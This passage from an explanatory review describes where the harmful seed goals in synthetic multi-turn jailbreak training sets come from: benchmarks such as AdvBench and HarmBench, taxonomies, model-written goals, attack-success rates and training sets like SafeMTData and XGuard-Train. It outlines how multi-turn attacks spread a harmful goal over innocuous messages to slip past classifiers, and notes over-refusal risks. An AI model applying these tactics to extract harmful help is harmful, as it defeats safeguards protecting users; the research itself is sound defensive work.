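# Where the harmful goals in synthetic multi-turn jailbreak training data come from, and which harms they cover

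## What is a seed goal, and how does it become a training example?

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of wording the input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks fit in one message, while others run over a whole conversation. To make models resist the longer kind, researchers train them on thousands of sample conversations in which the model gives a safe reply. Writing that many by hand would be slow, so programs write them, starting from a list of short statements that each name one harmful aim. Each statement is a seed goal, the full set is the seed list, and a conversation that a program writes towards a goal is an attack dialogue. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026)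 uses the term "seed goal", while other papers use "behaviour", "intent", "attack target" or "harmful query" for much the same thing.

A harmful request sent in a single message states its whole goal. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, describes an attacker who pursues a goal, a victim model that answers, and a judge that scores the answer against that goal. Over several turns, the attacker can advance the goal gradually and adapt to the replies, so that no one message shows all of it. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how harmless the separate messages look by running those from its own attack through Llama Guard 2, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe. The messages scored far lower than the same requests in plain words.

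The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge decides drew out the harmful content. Ren and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 51.0% against OpenAI's GPT-4o with at most two messages per dialogue, and 84.5% with at most five.

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on harmful requests paired with safe replies. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on dialogues from their own attack mixed with twice as much ordinary instruction data. The attack's success rate fell from 78% to 32%. The training also made the model somewhat worse at other work, lowering its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.9 to 73.3. They also tried circuit breakers, a training method that acts on the model's internal representations. With this method, the attack success rate was 28.0% after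 training on single-turn data and 16.5% after training on the multi-turn dialogues. Part of that gap probably exists because the same program produced both the multi-turn training dialogues and the attack used in the test.

### From the goal to the finished example

One mildly worded goal about consumer fraud is to have the model write misleading claims about a product's refund terms. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure used to build the XGuard-Train training set. Ren and colleagues built their training set, SafeMTData, in a broadly similar way.

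A language model receives the goal and writes several plans for reaching it, between two and five per goal in XGuard-Train. Each plan describes who the user claims to be, the setting, and roughly how the conversation moves from neutral topics towards the goal. All the plans for the refund goal end at the same misleading claims. An attacker model then plays the user, writing one message at a time based on the plan and the target model's replies. XGuard-Train used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 as target models.

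After each answer, the judge, usually also a language model, compares the answer with the goal. Rahman and colleagues use a scale from 1, a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 5, full compliance, and count only a 5 as success. The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the judge. Ren and colleagues had ten people annotate each answer, and by majority vote the ASR against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 70%. It was 74% with GPT-4o as the judge, 56% with Llama Guard 2 and 96% with OpenAI's moderation classifier. In a training pipeline, a judge's errors also affect the training data. If the judge wrongly marks a harmless answer as a success, a refusal replaces that answer, and the model is then trained to refuse something it should have done. If the judge misses a success, the harmful answer stays in the data unless a later check catches it.

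ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against the same model, Rahman and colleagues reached 70.7% with ten plans per goal and 97.6% with forty, so comparing two papers means little unless they use the same judge and number of attempts. An average over the whole seed list can also hide goals on which the attack never succeeds, so *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports the rate for each goal separately.

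Once the judge has marked an answer as harmful, a model writes a safe replacement. Rahman and colleagues give this model the conversation, the harmful answer and the text of the goal, and instruct it to write a refusal that explains the danger and fits the conversation. The rewriting template in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also includes an instruction to offer a safe alternative where one makes sense, such as accurate terms for the refund goal. Ren and colleagues put the refusal at the point where the target model first gave a harmful answer. The resulting training example is a conversation with a refusal where the target model complied. Conversations in XGuard-Train average about five exchanges.

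If every attempt at a goal fails, there is no harmful answer to replace, so a pipeline that keeps only successful dialogues, as Ren and colleagues' does, produces no training examples for that goal. Some categories may lose more goals than others. In Rahman and colleagues' attack tests on HarmBench, a public set of harmful goals, their method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on every cybercrime goal but on only 64.7% of the goals in the "harmful" category. Discarding the failures makes some sense because the target model already handles those goals, but the model being trained may be a different and weaker one. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) instead combines rewritten unsafe dialogues with dialogues in which the target stayed safe on its own, for a total of roughly 900 conversations.

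### What the example keeps of its goal

The goal's text does not appear in the finished example, and neither does any label for the kind of harm. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so as to raise

p(safe reply | conversation so far),

the probability of the safe reply given everything before it. Whatever the model learns about consumer fraud, it has to learn from conversations about consumer fraud and from refusals that mention it.

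A dialogue usually stays on the topic of its seed goal, but not always. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attacker models at OpenAI on a varied set of goals. Half of the reward for a successful attack depended on the assigned goal and half on a general moderation classifier. For one version of the attacker, 89% of attacks succeeded according to the classifier, but 15% did according to a check against the assigned goals. The attacker had mostly learned to elicit responses that the classifier would flag, regardless of the assigned goal. A long, careful seed list doesn't prevent this if the judge checks only for harm in general.

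Some pipelines therefore test the dialogue against its goal. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts both into embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model assigns to texts, and discards the dialogue if the two vectors point in directions too far apart. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system in which attacker and defender models train against each other. Its filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change to it, as well as attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations.

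The goal's specificity also matters, because the judge works from its wording. If the refund goal said only "deceive customers", a few general remarks on misleading advertising might pass as success. When the goal names the refund terms of a package holiday, the dialogue has to cover those terms before the judge labels it harmful, and the refusal will be about them too. Beutel and colleagues prompt their goal-writing model to name the particular offence and avoid phrases like "commit a crime".

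If a seed list leads to N examples and n of them come from one goal, that goal's weight in the safety training is n/N, assuming every example counts equally. Goals can have unequal weights without anyone intending it. If each goal gets two to five plans and each plan yields one usable dialogue, one goal can count two and a half times as much as another.

People who compile seed lists sort the goals into harm categories, named classes of harm such as fraud or self-harm. A harm taxonomy is a list of these categories with definitions. JailbreakBench, a public set of test goals, has ten categories, ranging from malware and physical harm to privacy and bad expert advice. The refund goal would fall under its "fraud/deception" category. The sample that Rahman and colleagues print from XGuard-Train lists a goal about fraudulent travel packages under "Financial Crimes". Song and colleagues sort their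 goals into 9 broad and 26 fine categories. The number of categories a data set is said to cover therefore depends heavily on which taxonomy is used.

### Variety of goals and variety of tactics

Suppose two teams each produce 3,000 training examples. One writes 30 dialogues for each of 100 goals, and the other writes one dialogue for each of 3,000 goals. The figures are invented, but the last row uses the number of fine categories in MultiBreak.

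| | 100 goals, 30 dialogues each | 3,000 goals, 1 dialogue each |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of the examples from one goal | 1% | 0.03% |
| Goals per category, if 26 categories share them equally | about 4 | about 115 |

The 100-goal set has thirty approaches to each goal, but only about four goals in each harm category. The 3,000-goal set has far more goals per category, with one approach to each. Published sets differ nearly as much in the number of dialogues per goal. Red Queen combines 1,400 goals with 40 dialogue templates to make 56,000 dialogues, but Song and colleagues count only 656 distinct goals in it after removing near-duplicates, or about 85 dialogues per distinct goal. Their own set, MultiBreak, has 10,389 dialogues on 2,665 distinct goals, or about four per goal.

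Attacks can vary in their goals, meaning what the attacker wants, and in their tactics, meaning how the attacker tries to get it. Beutel and colleagues handle these separately. One step of their method collects goals, and another trains a model to write attacks that pursue them. They found that varied goals did not guarantee varied attacks. In one pair of examples, the harms have little in common, but both attacks are requests for a satirical newspaper article and follow nearly the same pattern.

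To measure tactics alone, they subtract the part of each attack's embedding that the goals' embeddings can account for. What remains should reflect style, and they reward the attacker for making it differ from its own earlier attempts. The average style diversity of the attacks rose from 0.38 to 0.48, while the ordinary measure, which mixes goals and style, went from 0.15 to 0.14. These figures are rough, with three training runs per method and wide error bars, but they show that one measure can rise while the other barely changes. The authors also warn that attacks from a rival method scored as varied but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

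In papers on multi-turn data, "diversity" often refers only to tactics. Rahman and colleagues compute diversity by comparing attack plans for the same goal, and they report a mean of 0.702 for their plans, against 0.278 for the earlier method of Ren and colleagues. Ten plans for a single goal about a technical-support scam score 0.82, so a seed list containing only that goal would score above the full system's average. Ren and colleagues likewise compare repeated attempts at the same goal. These are reasonable ways to study an attack method, but they don't measure the range of harms in the training data.

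Tactics do matter for training, though, as one result suggests. Ren and colleagues' attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.0% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This fell to 21.4% after Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on SafeMTData, whose dialogues come from the same attack. Rahman and colleagues' own attack had an ASR of 85.5% before the fine-tuning and 91.8% after it. Both tests used goals from HarmBench, so the model had become much better at refusing the older attack's approach to those goals, but no better at refusing the newer one's. The comparison somewhat favors the newer attack, which had up to ten plans per goal while the older one had three, and whose settings Rahman and colleagues had tuned against this same fine-tuned model.

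## How are lists of harmful goals made?

A team that needs seed goals can copy them from a public benchmark, a set of test items that researchers use to compare models. It can also draw up a harm taxonomy and write goals for each category, or give a language model some category names and examples and ask it to write the goals. In practice, these methods overlap. A language model wrote the goals in one of the most widely copied benchmarks, and in at least one recent list a model also came up with most of the categories. For each list, it helps to know who chose the harms and who worded them, since these are often different people and sometimes language models.

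Many of the lists below date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field, but new data sets still take goals from them.

### Benchmarks, and what they took from each other

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions for testing an automated single-message attack. The researchers wrote only 50 instructions themselves. To get more, they repeatedly showed five of these, chosen at random, to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored (an open model without the usual training to refuse) and asked for ten new ones. The paper reports a total of 500, while *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026), which used the list to test a defence against jailbreaks, reports 520.

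Producing 500 goals at ten per round takes about fifty rounds, so each hand-written goal served as an example in about five of them. The 50 hand-written goals therefore strongly influenced which harms the list covers. A harm missing from them could still appear, but only if the model produced something unlike its examples.

The makers describe no check for repeats. Two of the fifteen sample goals they print are about identity theft and differ mainly in wording. Another is about committing an unspecified violent crime. Beutel and colleagues later told their goal-writing model to avoid this kind of phrasing.

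The makers justify their selection by pointing out that most chat models already refuse such requests when asked directly. By their own figures, GPT-4 complied with only 8.0% of the test goals without any attack, GPT-3.5 with 1.8% and Claude 2 with none. Choosing requests that models already refuse is sensible for measuring whether an attack breaks those refusals, but less so for choosing training goals, because it excludes harms that the models of 2023 freely helped with. The makers also expected that the list might have to change as developers changed what models should refuse.

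AdvBench has no categories, so anyone who wants to know what it covers has to sort its goals first. Reš and colleagues had a language model label the 520 goals, then combined them with the 100 in JailbreakBench to make a set that spans 14 categories. An earlier team had GPT-4 sort the goals of several benchmarks, including AdvBench, into 44 categories. Any statement about AdvBench's coverage therefore depends partly on the labelling model and the category scheme.

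People wrote the goals in HarmBench. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, started from the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, which are the companies' rules on what customers may do with their models. GPT-4 condensed the four policies into one summary, and several of the authors then wrote goals with the summary as a guide. There are 510 in all:

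- 200 "standard" goals, each a single sentence. The authors modelled these on AdvBench and on the goals of a 2023 red-teaming competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC).
- 100 goals that ask for copyrighted text.
- 100 "contextual" goals, each with a passage of background text that the request refers to.
- 110 goals that come with an image.

HarmBench revised its candidate goals several times to remove or change "dual-intent" goals, which many people might have for good reasons. One example is writing encryption functions, which both ransomware and ordinary security software need. HarmBench also aimed for a good part of the list to ask for things that a search engine wouldn't easily supply. To check this, one author searched the web for answers to 20 randomly chosen goals from each of three sets. The search succeeded for 50% of the AdvBench goals, 55% of those in another older set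 called MaliciousInstruct, and none of HarmBench's contextual goals. The test was rough, since one person checked only 20 goals per set, and it left out HarmBench's 200 standard goals, which are most like AdvBench's.

The dual-intent filter suits a benchmark because refusal is nearly always the right response to the goals that remain. In a training set, if all the harmful examples are clear cases, they don't show the model how to separate harmful requests from acceptable ones. The model may then learn to refuse anything on a similar topic, which researchers call over-refusal.

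*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. It has 100 harmful goals, ten in each of ten categories, and each goal has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful goal concerns a fake charity, and its counterpart concerns businesses that have misused charitable donations. A team that copied both halves of each pair would have harmless examples as well as harmful ones.

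Of Chao and colleagues' 100 harmful goals, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from the TDC competition and HarmBench, and 55 are new. They had found that many existing sets contained duplicates or goals that no model could fulfil, so they made sure that each of theirs was unique and achievable in text. An unachievable goal mainly lowers the scores in a benchmark, but in a training pipeline that keeps only successful attacks, it may yield no example unless the judge is lenient. HarmBench's judge, for instance, counts a clear attempt as a success even if the resulting program wouldn't run.

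Attacks don't always succeed as often on the new goals as on the borrowed ones. One automated attack succeeded against Vicuna, an open model, on 83% of the goals from AdvBench, 81% of those from TDC and HarmBench, and 58% of the new ones. Against GPT-4, the same attack succeeded on 28%, 44% and 31%. Only 18 goals came from AdvBench, so a single goal changes the AdvBench rate by more than five points, and Chao and colleagues think the mix of categories probably explains why success rates are often lower on the new goals. Still, a team that replaces one list with another of the same size shouldn't expect the same attack success rate.

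*SORRY-Bench* has 440 goals, ten in each of 44 categories. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) first collected goals from ten older sets. After they removed duplicates and poor items, many of the categories had too few goals, so they wrote many new ones. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to a goal in the older sets. That count misses paraphrases, but they also compared the goals by shared words and again concluded that a large part of the list is new or heavily altered.

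The family tree of these lists, with two sets from 2026 that descend from them, looks like this:

| List | Older lists it drew on | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | none | – |
| HarmBench (2024) | AdvBench, TDC 2023 | the pattern for its 200 standard goals |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | AdvBench, TDC 2023, HarmBench | 45 of its 100 goals |
| SORRY-Bench (2024) | ten sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench | categories, and 26 of its 440 goals word for word |
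| MultiBreak (2026) | fourteen sets, including all four above | a pool of 3,010 goals after filtering |
| General-harm test set in AlcaTRAz (2026) | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | all of its 620 goals |

Goals produced in 2023 with one model and 50 examples are still in use three years later, and some enter the same list by more than one route. Reš and colleagues' 620 goals combine 520 from AdvBench with 100 from Chao and colleagues, but 18 of those 100 also came from AdvBench. If Chao and colleagues left the wording of those 18 unchanged, the list has 602 distinct goals.

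Song and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale when they built MultiBreak from five multi-turn and nine single-turn datasets. They used embeddings to find groups of near-duplicates and kept the version with the best attack performance from each group. To discard items that weren't really harmful, they ran each multi-turn dialogue against closed commercial models and kept those with a high success rate. This seems a doubtful test of harmfulness, because a dialogue so plainly dangerous that every model refuses it would also score low. For single-turn goals, they used GPT-4o-mini to check for harm, which avoids that problem but relies on one model's classification.

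### Taxonomies filled with goals

A seed list usually has a fixed or roughly fixed number of goals for each category, so the choice of categories strongly affects which harms the list covers. A harm without its own category appears only if someone puts it under a vague one, such as HarmBench's "General Harm".

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both draw partly on OpenAI's policies, but they cover different harms. One of HarmBench's seven subject categories is copyright, which has no counterpart among JailbreakBench's ten. JailbreakBench has ten goals on tailored legal, economic or medical advice and ten on high-risk government decisions, and HarmBench has no category for either. Neither benchmark has a separate category for self-harm. Mazeika and colleagues write that HarmBench's categories roughly follow the concerns of regulators at the time and the high-profile lawsuits against AI companies.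 This is a reasonable way to choose categories, but it ties the list to the public debate of early 2024.

A company's policy also mixes rules against severe harm with rules that limit the company's liability, and a list built from it doesn't distinguish between them. Legal advice is an example. Of the more than 50 models that Xie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused requests for it. If a training set includes goals on legal advice because a policy mentions it, the trained model will learn to refuse something that most developers allow.

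Laws differ between countries, so a heading like "illegal activities" covers different things in different places. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. They prefer many narrow categories, so that a developer can drop the ones that don't apply.

To build their 44 categories, they first pooled the taxonomies of the ten older sets and split broad headings into narrower ones, such as fraud or crimes involving animals. GPT-4 then assigned every goal from those sets to a category, or to "Others" if none fitted. Four of the authors read everything under "Others" and discussed whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated the whole procedure until all four agreed that no more changes were needed.

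This is the most careful of the methods described here, but it can only create a new category from a goal that already exists, however many times it is repeated. If none of the ten older sets contains a goal on some harm, nothing about that harm will land under "Others", and the four readers will not notice that it is missing. The result brings together what researchers had thought of by early 2024.

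The 14 harm labels in BeaverTails, a 2023 collection of questions and answers, are another ready-made set of headings. They describe a model's answers, so someone who borrows them still has to decide what a person aiming at each harm would ask for.

One way to find harms that earlier research missed is to start from rules written for other purposes. *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its risk categories from the safety guidelines of eight domains, including finance, law and code generation. It criticises existing benchmarks for ad hoc taxonomies with no grounding in actual safety policies. PolyGuard tests guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen a chat model's input and output, but the same method could produce seed goals.

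The refund goal from the previous section shows what this might add. A writer given a general heading such as "fraud" will probably think of one or two misleading claims about refunds and move on to other kinds of fraud. Consumer finance guidelines would deal separately with topics such as hidden fees, cancellation rights and false statements about who guarantees a deposit, and each could become a goal. Kang and colleagues also note that the same category can mean different things in different domains. For example, giving confidential information to an outsider breaks different rules in a bank and in a law firm, so one goal on "privacy" wouldn't cover both.

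However, covering more categories may make a model worse at detecting common harms. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrail models and found that newer ones covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on the common ones. The models were finished classifiers from different developers, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the wider coverage caused the decline.

*Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) uses a much simpler scheme for its 1,500 attack dialogues, with 1,000 goals about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Kumarappan and Mujoo chose only these two headings themselves. GPT-5 then listed 100 categories of illegal activity and, in batches, ten narrower topics for each. For offensive content, they asked GPT-5 which content of this kind violates its usage policies, had it list 100 categories with five subtopics each, and finally had it state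 beliefs that it would not defend. This list therefore also draws on a company's policy, but only as GPT-5 described it.

GPT-5 apparently defended most of the beliefs that it had said it wouldn't defend. When Kumarappan and Mujoo sent it only the last message of each dialogue in the offensive track, their judge counted 78.8% of its answers as harmful. On the same 500 messages, the judge counted none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers as harmful, and 0.6% of Claude 3 Haiku's. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.0% of the answers they checked, so random errors probably don't explain the difference. The reason may be that each message is a request to explain a view as well as defend it, and developers may reasonably disagree on whether a model should explain how someone with an offensive belief thinks. Safety fine-tuning on these goals would train a model to refuse such explanations, perhaps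 without anyone on the team having discussed whether it should.

The two tracks also leave out harms that are neither illegal nor offensive, such as confident but wrong medical advice and many forms of political manipulation. Adding more goals within the two tracks would not reliably cover these harms. Kumarappan and Mujoo name misinformation as a topic for future work.

### Goals written by language models

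AdvBench gave a model examples of harmful goals and asked for more like them. Automating Deception (Kumarappan and Mujoo) asked a model for an outline first, then for the goals under each heading.

Prompting with examples gives some control over style and length, because the model imitates the examples. However, the AdvBench procedure did not show the model the goals it had written in earlier rounds, so it could return to identity theft or hacking whenever the examples suggested them. An outline reduces repetition, because the model writes the ten topics under a heading together and is unlikely to give the same one twice. Two neighbouring headings can still lead to the same topic, and Kumarappan and Mujoo count 1,175 unique topics in their 1,500 dialogues.

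The outline has its own bias. The model produced 100 categories because that was the number requested. It presumably listed serious and common crimes first, and by the end it may have been adding anything that would fill the list. Each category still received ten goals, so if each goal leads to the same number of training examples, a marginal offence at the end of the list gets as much weight as a serious one at the beginning.

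Two well-known training sets combine category names with examples or detailed instructions. WildJailbreak, from 2024, contains about 50,000 "vanilla" harmful requests, meaning requests that are not disguised. GPT-4 wrote them for 13 risk categories, or nearly 4,000 per category, compared with ten in SORRY-Bench. For circuit breakers, the training method mentioned in the previous section, an uncensored model wrote about 5,000 short harmful requests from a few examples and a range of harm categories. The researchers then removed requests worded too much like HarmBench's standard goals.

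People can't realistically read a list this size several times, as Mazeika and colleagues did with theirs, so filters have to do most of the checking. A filter catches only the faults its designer expected. For example, a similarity filter will remove repeated versions of the same fraud, but it won't detect that all the fraud goals involve e-mail and none involve insurance.

The choice of writing model also matters, because a model with safety training may refuse to write harmful goals or may write milder ones. Similarly, when Song and colleagues prompted such models to turn goals into attack dialogues, the models often refused or wrote something that didn't match the goal. An uncensored model avoids this problem, but those available in 2023 were weaker writers. GPT-5 produced 1,500 goals for Kumarappan and Mujoo, perhaps because they asked it mainly to name topics, which is far less sensitive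 than asking for help with them. It is hard to tell from the finished list whether GPT-5 left out the most sensitive topics, since there is nothing to compare the list with.

### Cost, quality and overlap with the tests

Copying a benchmark takes almost no work, which is probably the main reason for a small project to do it. The goals have usually had some checking, and other researchers know them. The drawback is that the same goals are also used for testing. A team that trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench has trained on up to 18 of the 100 test goals, perhaps without knowing it. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of HarmBench's 510 goals for development, and they forbid tuning a defence on the other 410 or on anything that means the same. Following this rule takes some care when the goals have been copied through several later collections.

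Filling a taxonomy by hand takes far more time. Several authors wrote the HarmBench goals and went over them repeatedly, and SORRY-Bench needed four people and multiple rounds of review just for its categories. Both lists are small as a result. A hand-written goal can be very specific, as HarmBench's contextual goals are, because the writer can think of a particular person, document or situation. People also repeat themselves less in 440 goals than a model does in several thousand, although this is due as much to the shorter list as to the human writer.

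A language model can write thousands of goals in the time a person needs to write a few. It tends towards typical cases, which in AdvBench are often vague. This is partly due to prompting, since a model writes narrower goals when given narrow headings and specific examples. Model-written goals may not be independent of the tests, even when they are new. The model was probably trained on public benchmarks, and its category names often come from the same company policies as the test's categories. That is why the circuit-breaker team needed a filter even though a model wrote its goals from scratch.

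These considerations favour having people choose the categories from external rules, having a model write many goals per category, and having people read a sample from each. This is a judgement about likely faults rather than a measured result, because the papers discussed here don't compare such a list with the alternatives under equal conditions.

### Do any of the goals come from real misuse?

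Hardly any of these goals seem to come from records of what people have tried to do with a chat model. Mazeika and colleagues worked from policies, Xie and colleagues from older research sets, Kang and colleagues from guidelines, and AdvBench's creators from their own ideas. For WildJailbreak, researchers searched logs of real user chats for tactics people use to get round a model's refusals, but they had GPT-4 write the goals.

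The AlcaTRAz experiments show the same imbalance. Reš and colleagues used 1,120 questions that people had posted on Quora, a question-and-answer website, to check that their defence didn't spoil ordinary answers. They also used 1,120 harmful requests from research data sets, including 500 from a set devoted to cybersecurity. The harmless questions therefore reflect, at least roughly, what people ask, but cybersecurity makes up 45% of the harmful requests because of the data sets that the researchers combined.

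MultiBreak's goals come from fourteen earlier research sets, so their uneven spread over categories depends first on what other researchers chose to write. Song and colleagues write that the spread reflects real-world conditions, but showing this would require evidence from actual use.

Records of misuse would change the proportions of harms in these lists. Ten goals per category is convenient for a benchmark, but people presumably don't attempt each harm equally often. A developer who knew the real frequencies could include more training examples for common harms, or decide against it for good reasons.

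Seed goals taken from usage logs would also include the kind of ambiguous requests that HarmBench filtered out. A person who wants encryption code for ransomware has no reason to mention the ransomware. In a log, this request looks just like one from a security engineer, and the difference appears only later in the conversation, if at all. Multi-turn training is supposed to handle such cases, but the usual seed goals state the harmful purpose outright. An attack dialogue can hide that purpose, but it still leads to a goal that was unambiguous from the start.

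Real requests come with details too, such as a draft letter, a customer's file or a piece of code. HarmBench's contextual goals imitate this, and attacks succeeded on them much more often than on the single-sentence goals. If this is also true in real use, tests based on a list of short, general goals underestimate how often models give harmful help.

Differences in wording matter less for multi-turn training sets than for single-message tests. Xie and colleagues rewrote all 440 of their goals as commands, then produced 20 variants of each, with changes such as slang, spelling mistakes and other languages. This added 8,800 requests, which help test whether a model's refusals depend on phrasing. They add little to a multi-turn training set, because the attacker model writes its own messages and the variants all express the same 440 goals.

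Logs also have serious gaps. They only show what people tried on one service with the models of that time, and researchers can only label misuse that they or a classifier recognise. Someone who got harmful help through a long, innocent-looking conversation may not be counted. Requests involving the gravest harms, such as biological weapons, are so rare that a list matching the logs' proportions might include none. Privacy is another obstacle, since a detailed request may identify the person who made it or the intended victim. A developer with access to logs could use them to correct a list's proportions and add missing topics, but would still need another source of goals for rare and severe harms.

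## Which goal lists do the published multi-turn training sets use?

People who build multi-turn training sets mostly take their seed goals from existing lists and spend their effort on the attacks and refusals. Readers therefore usually can't tell from a training set's name who chose its harms. The table shows which people or models first worded the goals in five sets.

| Training set | Date | Where the goals came from | Who first wrote them | Goals | Harm categories | Dialogues per goal | Total dialogues | What is public |
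|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | 2024 | circuit-breaker training set | an uncensored language model | 600 | none reported | about 2.8 | 1,680 | the dialogues |
| X-Boundary's data | 2025 | SafeMTData | the same model | the same 600 | none reported | about 2.8 | the same 1,680 | the dialogues, through SafeMTData |
| XGuard-Train | 2025 | WildJailbreak | GPT-4 | 10,000 | 13 | about 3.1 | 30,695 | the dialogues, and 15 sample goals |
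| MTSA | 2025 | five older sets | mostly language models | 2,073, with 600 drawn in each of three rounds | none reported | varies by round | no fixed total | a collection of attack dialogues, and the source sets |
| *Into the Gray Zone* | 2026 | JailbreakBench | several earlier teams, partly with a model | 100 | 10 | about 9 | about 900 | the goals, through JailbreakBench |

The dialogues per goal are simple averages, so single goals may have more or fewer.

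### SafeMTData and the defences that share its goals

Ren and colleagues sampled the goals for SafeMTData from the roughly 5,000 harmful requests that an uncensored model had written for circuit breakers. WizardLM-2-8x22B, an open model, wrote the attacks against deepseek-chat, which also wrote the refusals. People therefore influenced the choice of harms mainly through the category names and the few examples that the circuit-breaker team had given the uncensored model.

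It isn't quite clear how many goals the finished set contains. Ren and colleagues report 600 goals and 1,680 dialogues in the main text. In the appendix, they describe collecting 1,000 successful dialogues and making three for each goal, but 600 goals would then give 1,800 dialogues. The simplest explanation is that they aimed for three per goal and some goals fell short. If no goal has more than three dialogues, 1,680 dialogues require at least 560 goals, so the true number is between 560 and 600. The figure of 1,000 may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which had a different title and called the attack ActorAttack instead of ActorBreaker.

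The 600 goals are about 12% of the circuit-breaker list they came from, so SafeMTData could completely miss a harm that has only a few goals on that list. Ren and colleagues don't say whether the draw was random. If it was, a topic with ten goals among the 5,000 would have about a 28% chance of having none among the 600, and a topic with five goals would have about a 53% chance.

A gap of this kind carries over into every defence that trains on the same dialogues. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, compared several ways of training a model against multi-turn attacks, and they used SafeMTData's dialogues for all of them. Three of the researchers had also worked on SafeMTData. The methods were:

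- supervised fine-tuning on the refusals;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to prefer the refusal to a harmful answer;
- gradient ascent, which makes the harmful answer less likely;
- circuit breakers;
- X-Boundary, their own method, which extends circuit breakers by pushing the model's representations of harmful text away from those of harmless questions on sensitive topics.

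Supervised fine-tuning could use SafeMTData as it was, but the other methods needed harmful answers, which had been replaced with refusals in SafeMTData. Lu and colleagues sent the attack messages to deepseek-chat again and kept the answers that HarmBench's classifier marked as harmful. This added no new goals. Most of the attacks presumably worked again, since Ren and colleagues had also used deepseek-chat as the target when they made the dialogues.

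For circuit-breaker training, Lu and colleagues added these answers to the method's original training data, and X-Boundary builds on the same mixture. SafeMTData's 600 goals came from the original data, so they were probably in the mixture twice, once as plain requests and once through the dialogues, while the other 4,400 or so goals were in it once. This extra weight seems to have been unintended.

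Lu and colleagues trained three main models with each of these methods, and Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned further models on SafeMTData to compare it with their own set. These results provide some evidence about the training methods, because the goals stay much the same while the method changes. For the same reason, they provide only a single case for studying the choice of goals. If SafeMTData happened to have no goals on insurance fraud, for example, none of these experiments could show what difference such goals would have made.

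### XGuard-Train's larger sample

XGuard-Train draws on WildJailbreak, for which GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 undisguised harmful requests. Rahman and colleagues sampled 10,000 of them "proportionately", which presumably means that each category kept its share of the original list. If so, XGuard-Train has the same balance of harms as that list. Liwei Jiang was a lead author of both papers, so, as with X-Boundary, the borrowing happened partly within one group of researchers.

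A one-in-five sample is less likely to miss a topic than SafeMTData's sample. If the draw within each category was random, a topic with ten goals in WildJailbreak would have about an 11% chance of being left out entirely. Proportionate sampling keeps whole categories from being dropped, but it can still miss topics within them.

XGuard-Train has about 18 times as many dialogues as SafeMTData and about 17 times as many goals, though Rahman and colleagues describe it as twenty times larger. It is larger almost entirely because it has more goals, since the two sets have almost the same number of dialogues per goal. Conversations average 5.10 exchanges in XGuard-Train and 5.08 in SafeMTData.

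The number of categories is less certain than the number of goals. Rahman and colleagues report 13 categories, but the sample of goals in their appendix has 15 different labels, including "Threats and Intimidation", "Cyberbullying" and "Animal Abuse". The labels may be subdivisions of the 13 categories, but the paper has no key matching the two.

Some of the goals GPT-4 wrote in this sample are broad, such as one about getting into another person's account that names neither the account nor the service. One asks for last week's internal surveillance footage from a government building. A chat model wouldn't have that footage, so this is the kind of unachievable goal that Chao and colleagues kept out of JailbreakBench. The only goal printed under "Self-Harm" is about detoxes and extreme weight-loss programmes. Fifteen goals out of 10,000 are too few to show how common such goals are, but they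 do show that a category's name only loosely describes its contents.

Rahman and colleagues report only the final total of 30,695 dialogues, not how many of the 10,000 goals are represented in it, so some goals may have no dialogues at all. Each goal had two to five plans, which means there were between 20,000 and 50,000 attempts. If the average was 3.5 plans per goal, about 88% of the attempts led to a dialogue in the finished set, and if it was closer to three, almost all of them did.

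The tested models were trained on even less of the list, because training used a subset of about 14,000 dialogues. The number of goals in this subset depends on how the dialogues were selected. If all the dialogues for each chosen goal were kept together, the subset would cover about 4,600 goals. If dialogues were picked at random from a set with three per goal, it would cover about 8,400. Both are far more than SafeMTData's 600, but citing the results as evidence for training on 10,000 goals probably overstates the number.

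Rahman and colleagues released the full set on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, to users who agree to use it only for research and defence. Those users can check some of these points directly. Checking is easier if each dialogue includes the text of its goal, because otherwise they have to infer the goal from the conversation, and several similar goals could fit.

### MTSA's pool of older lists

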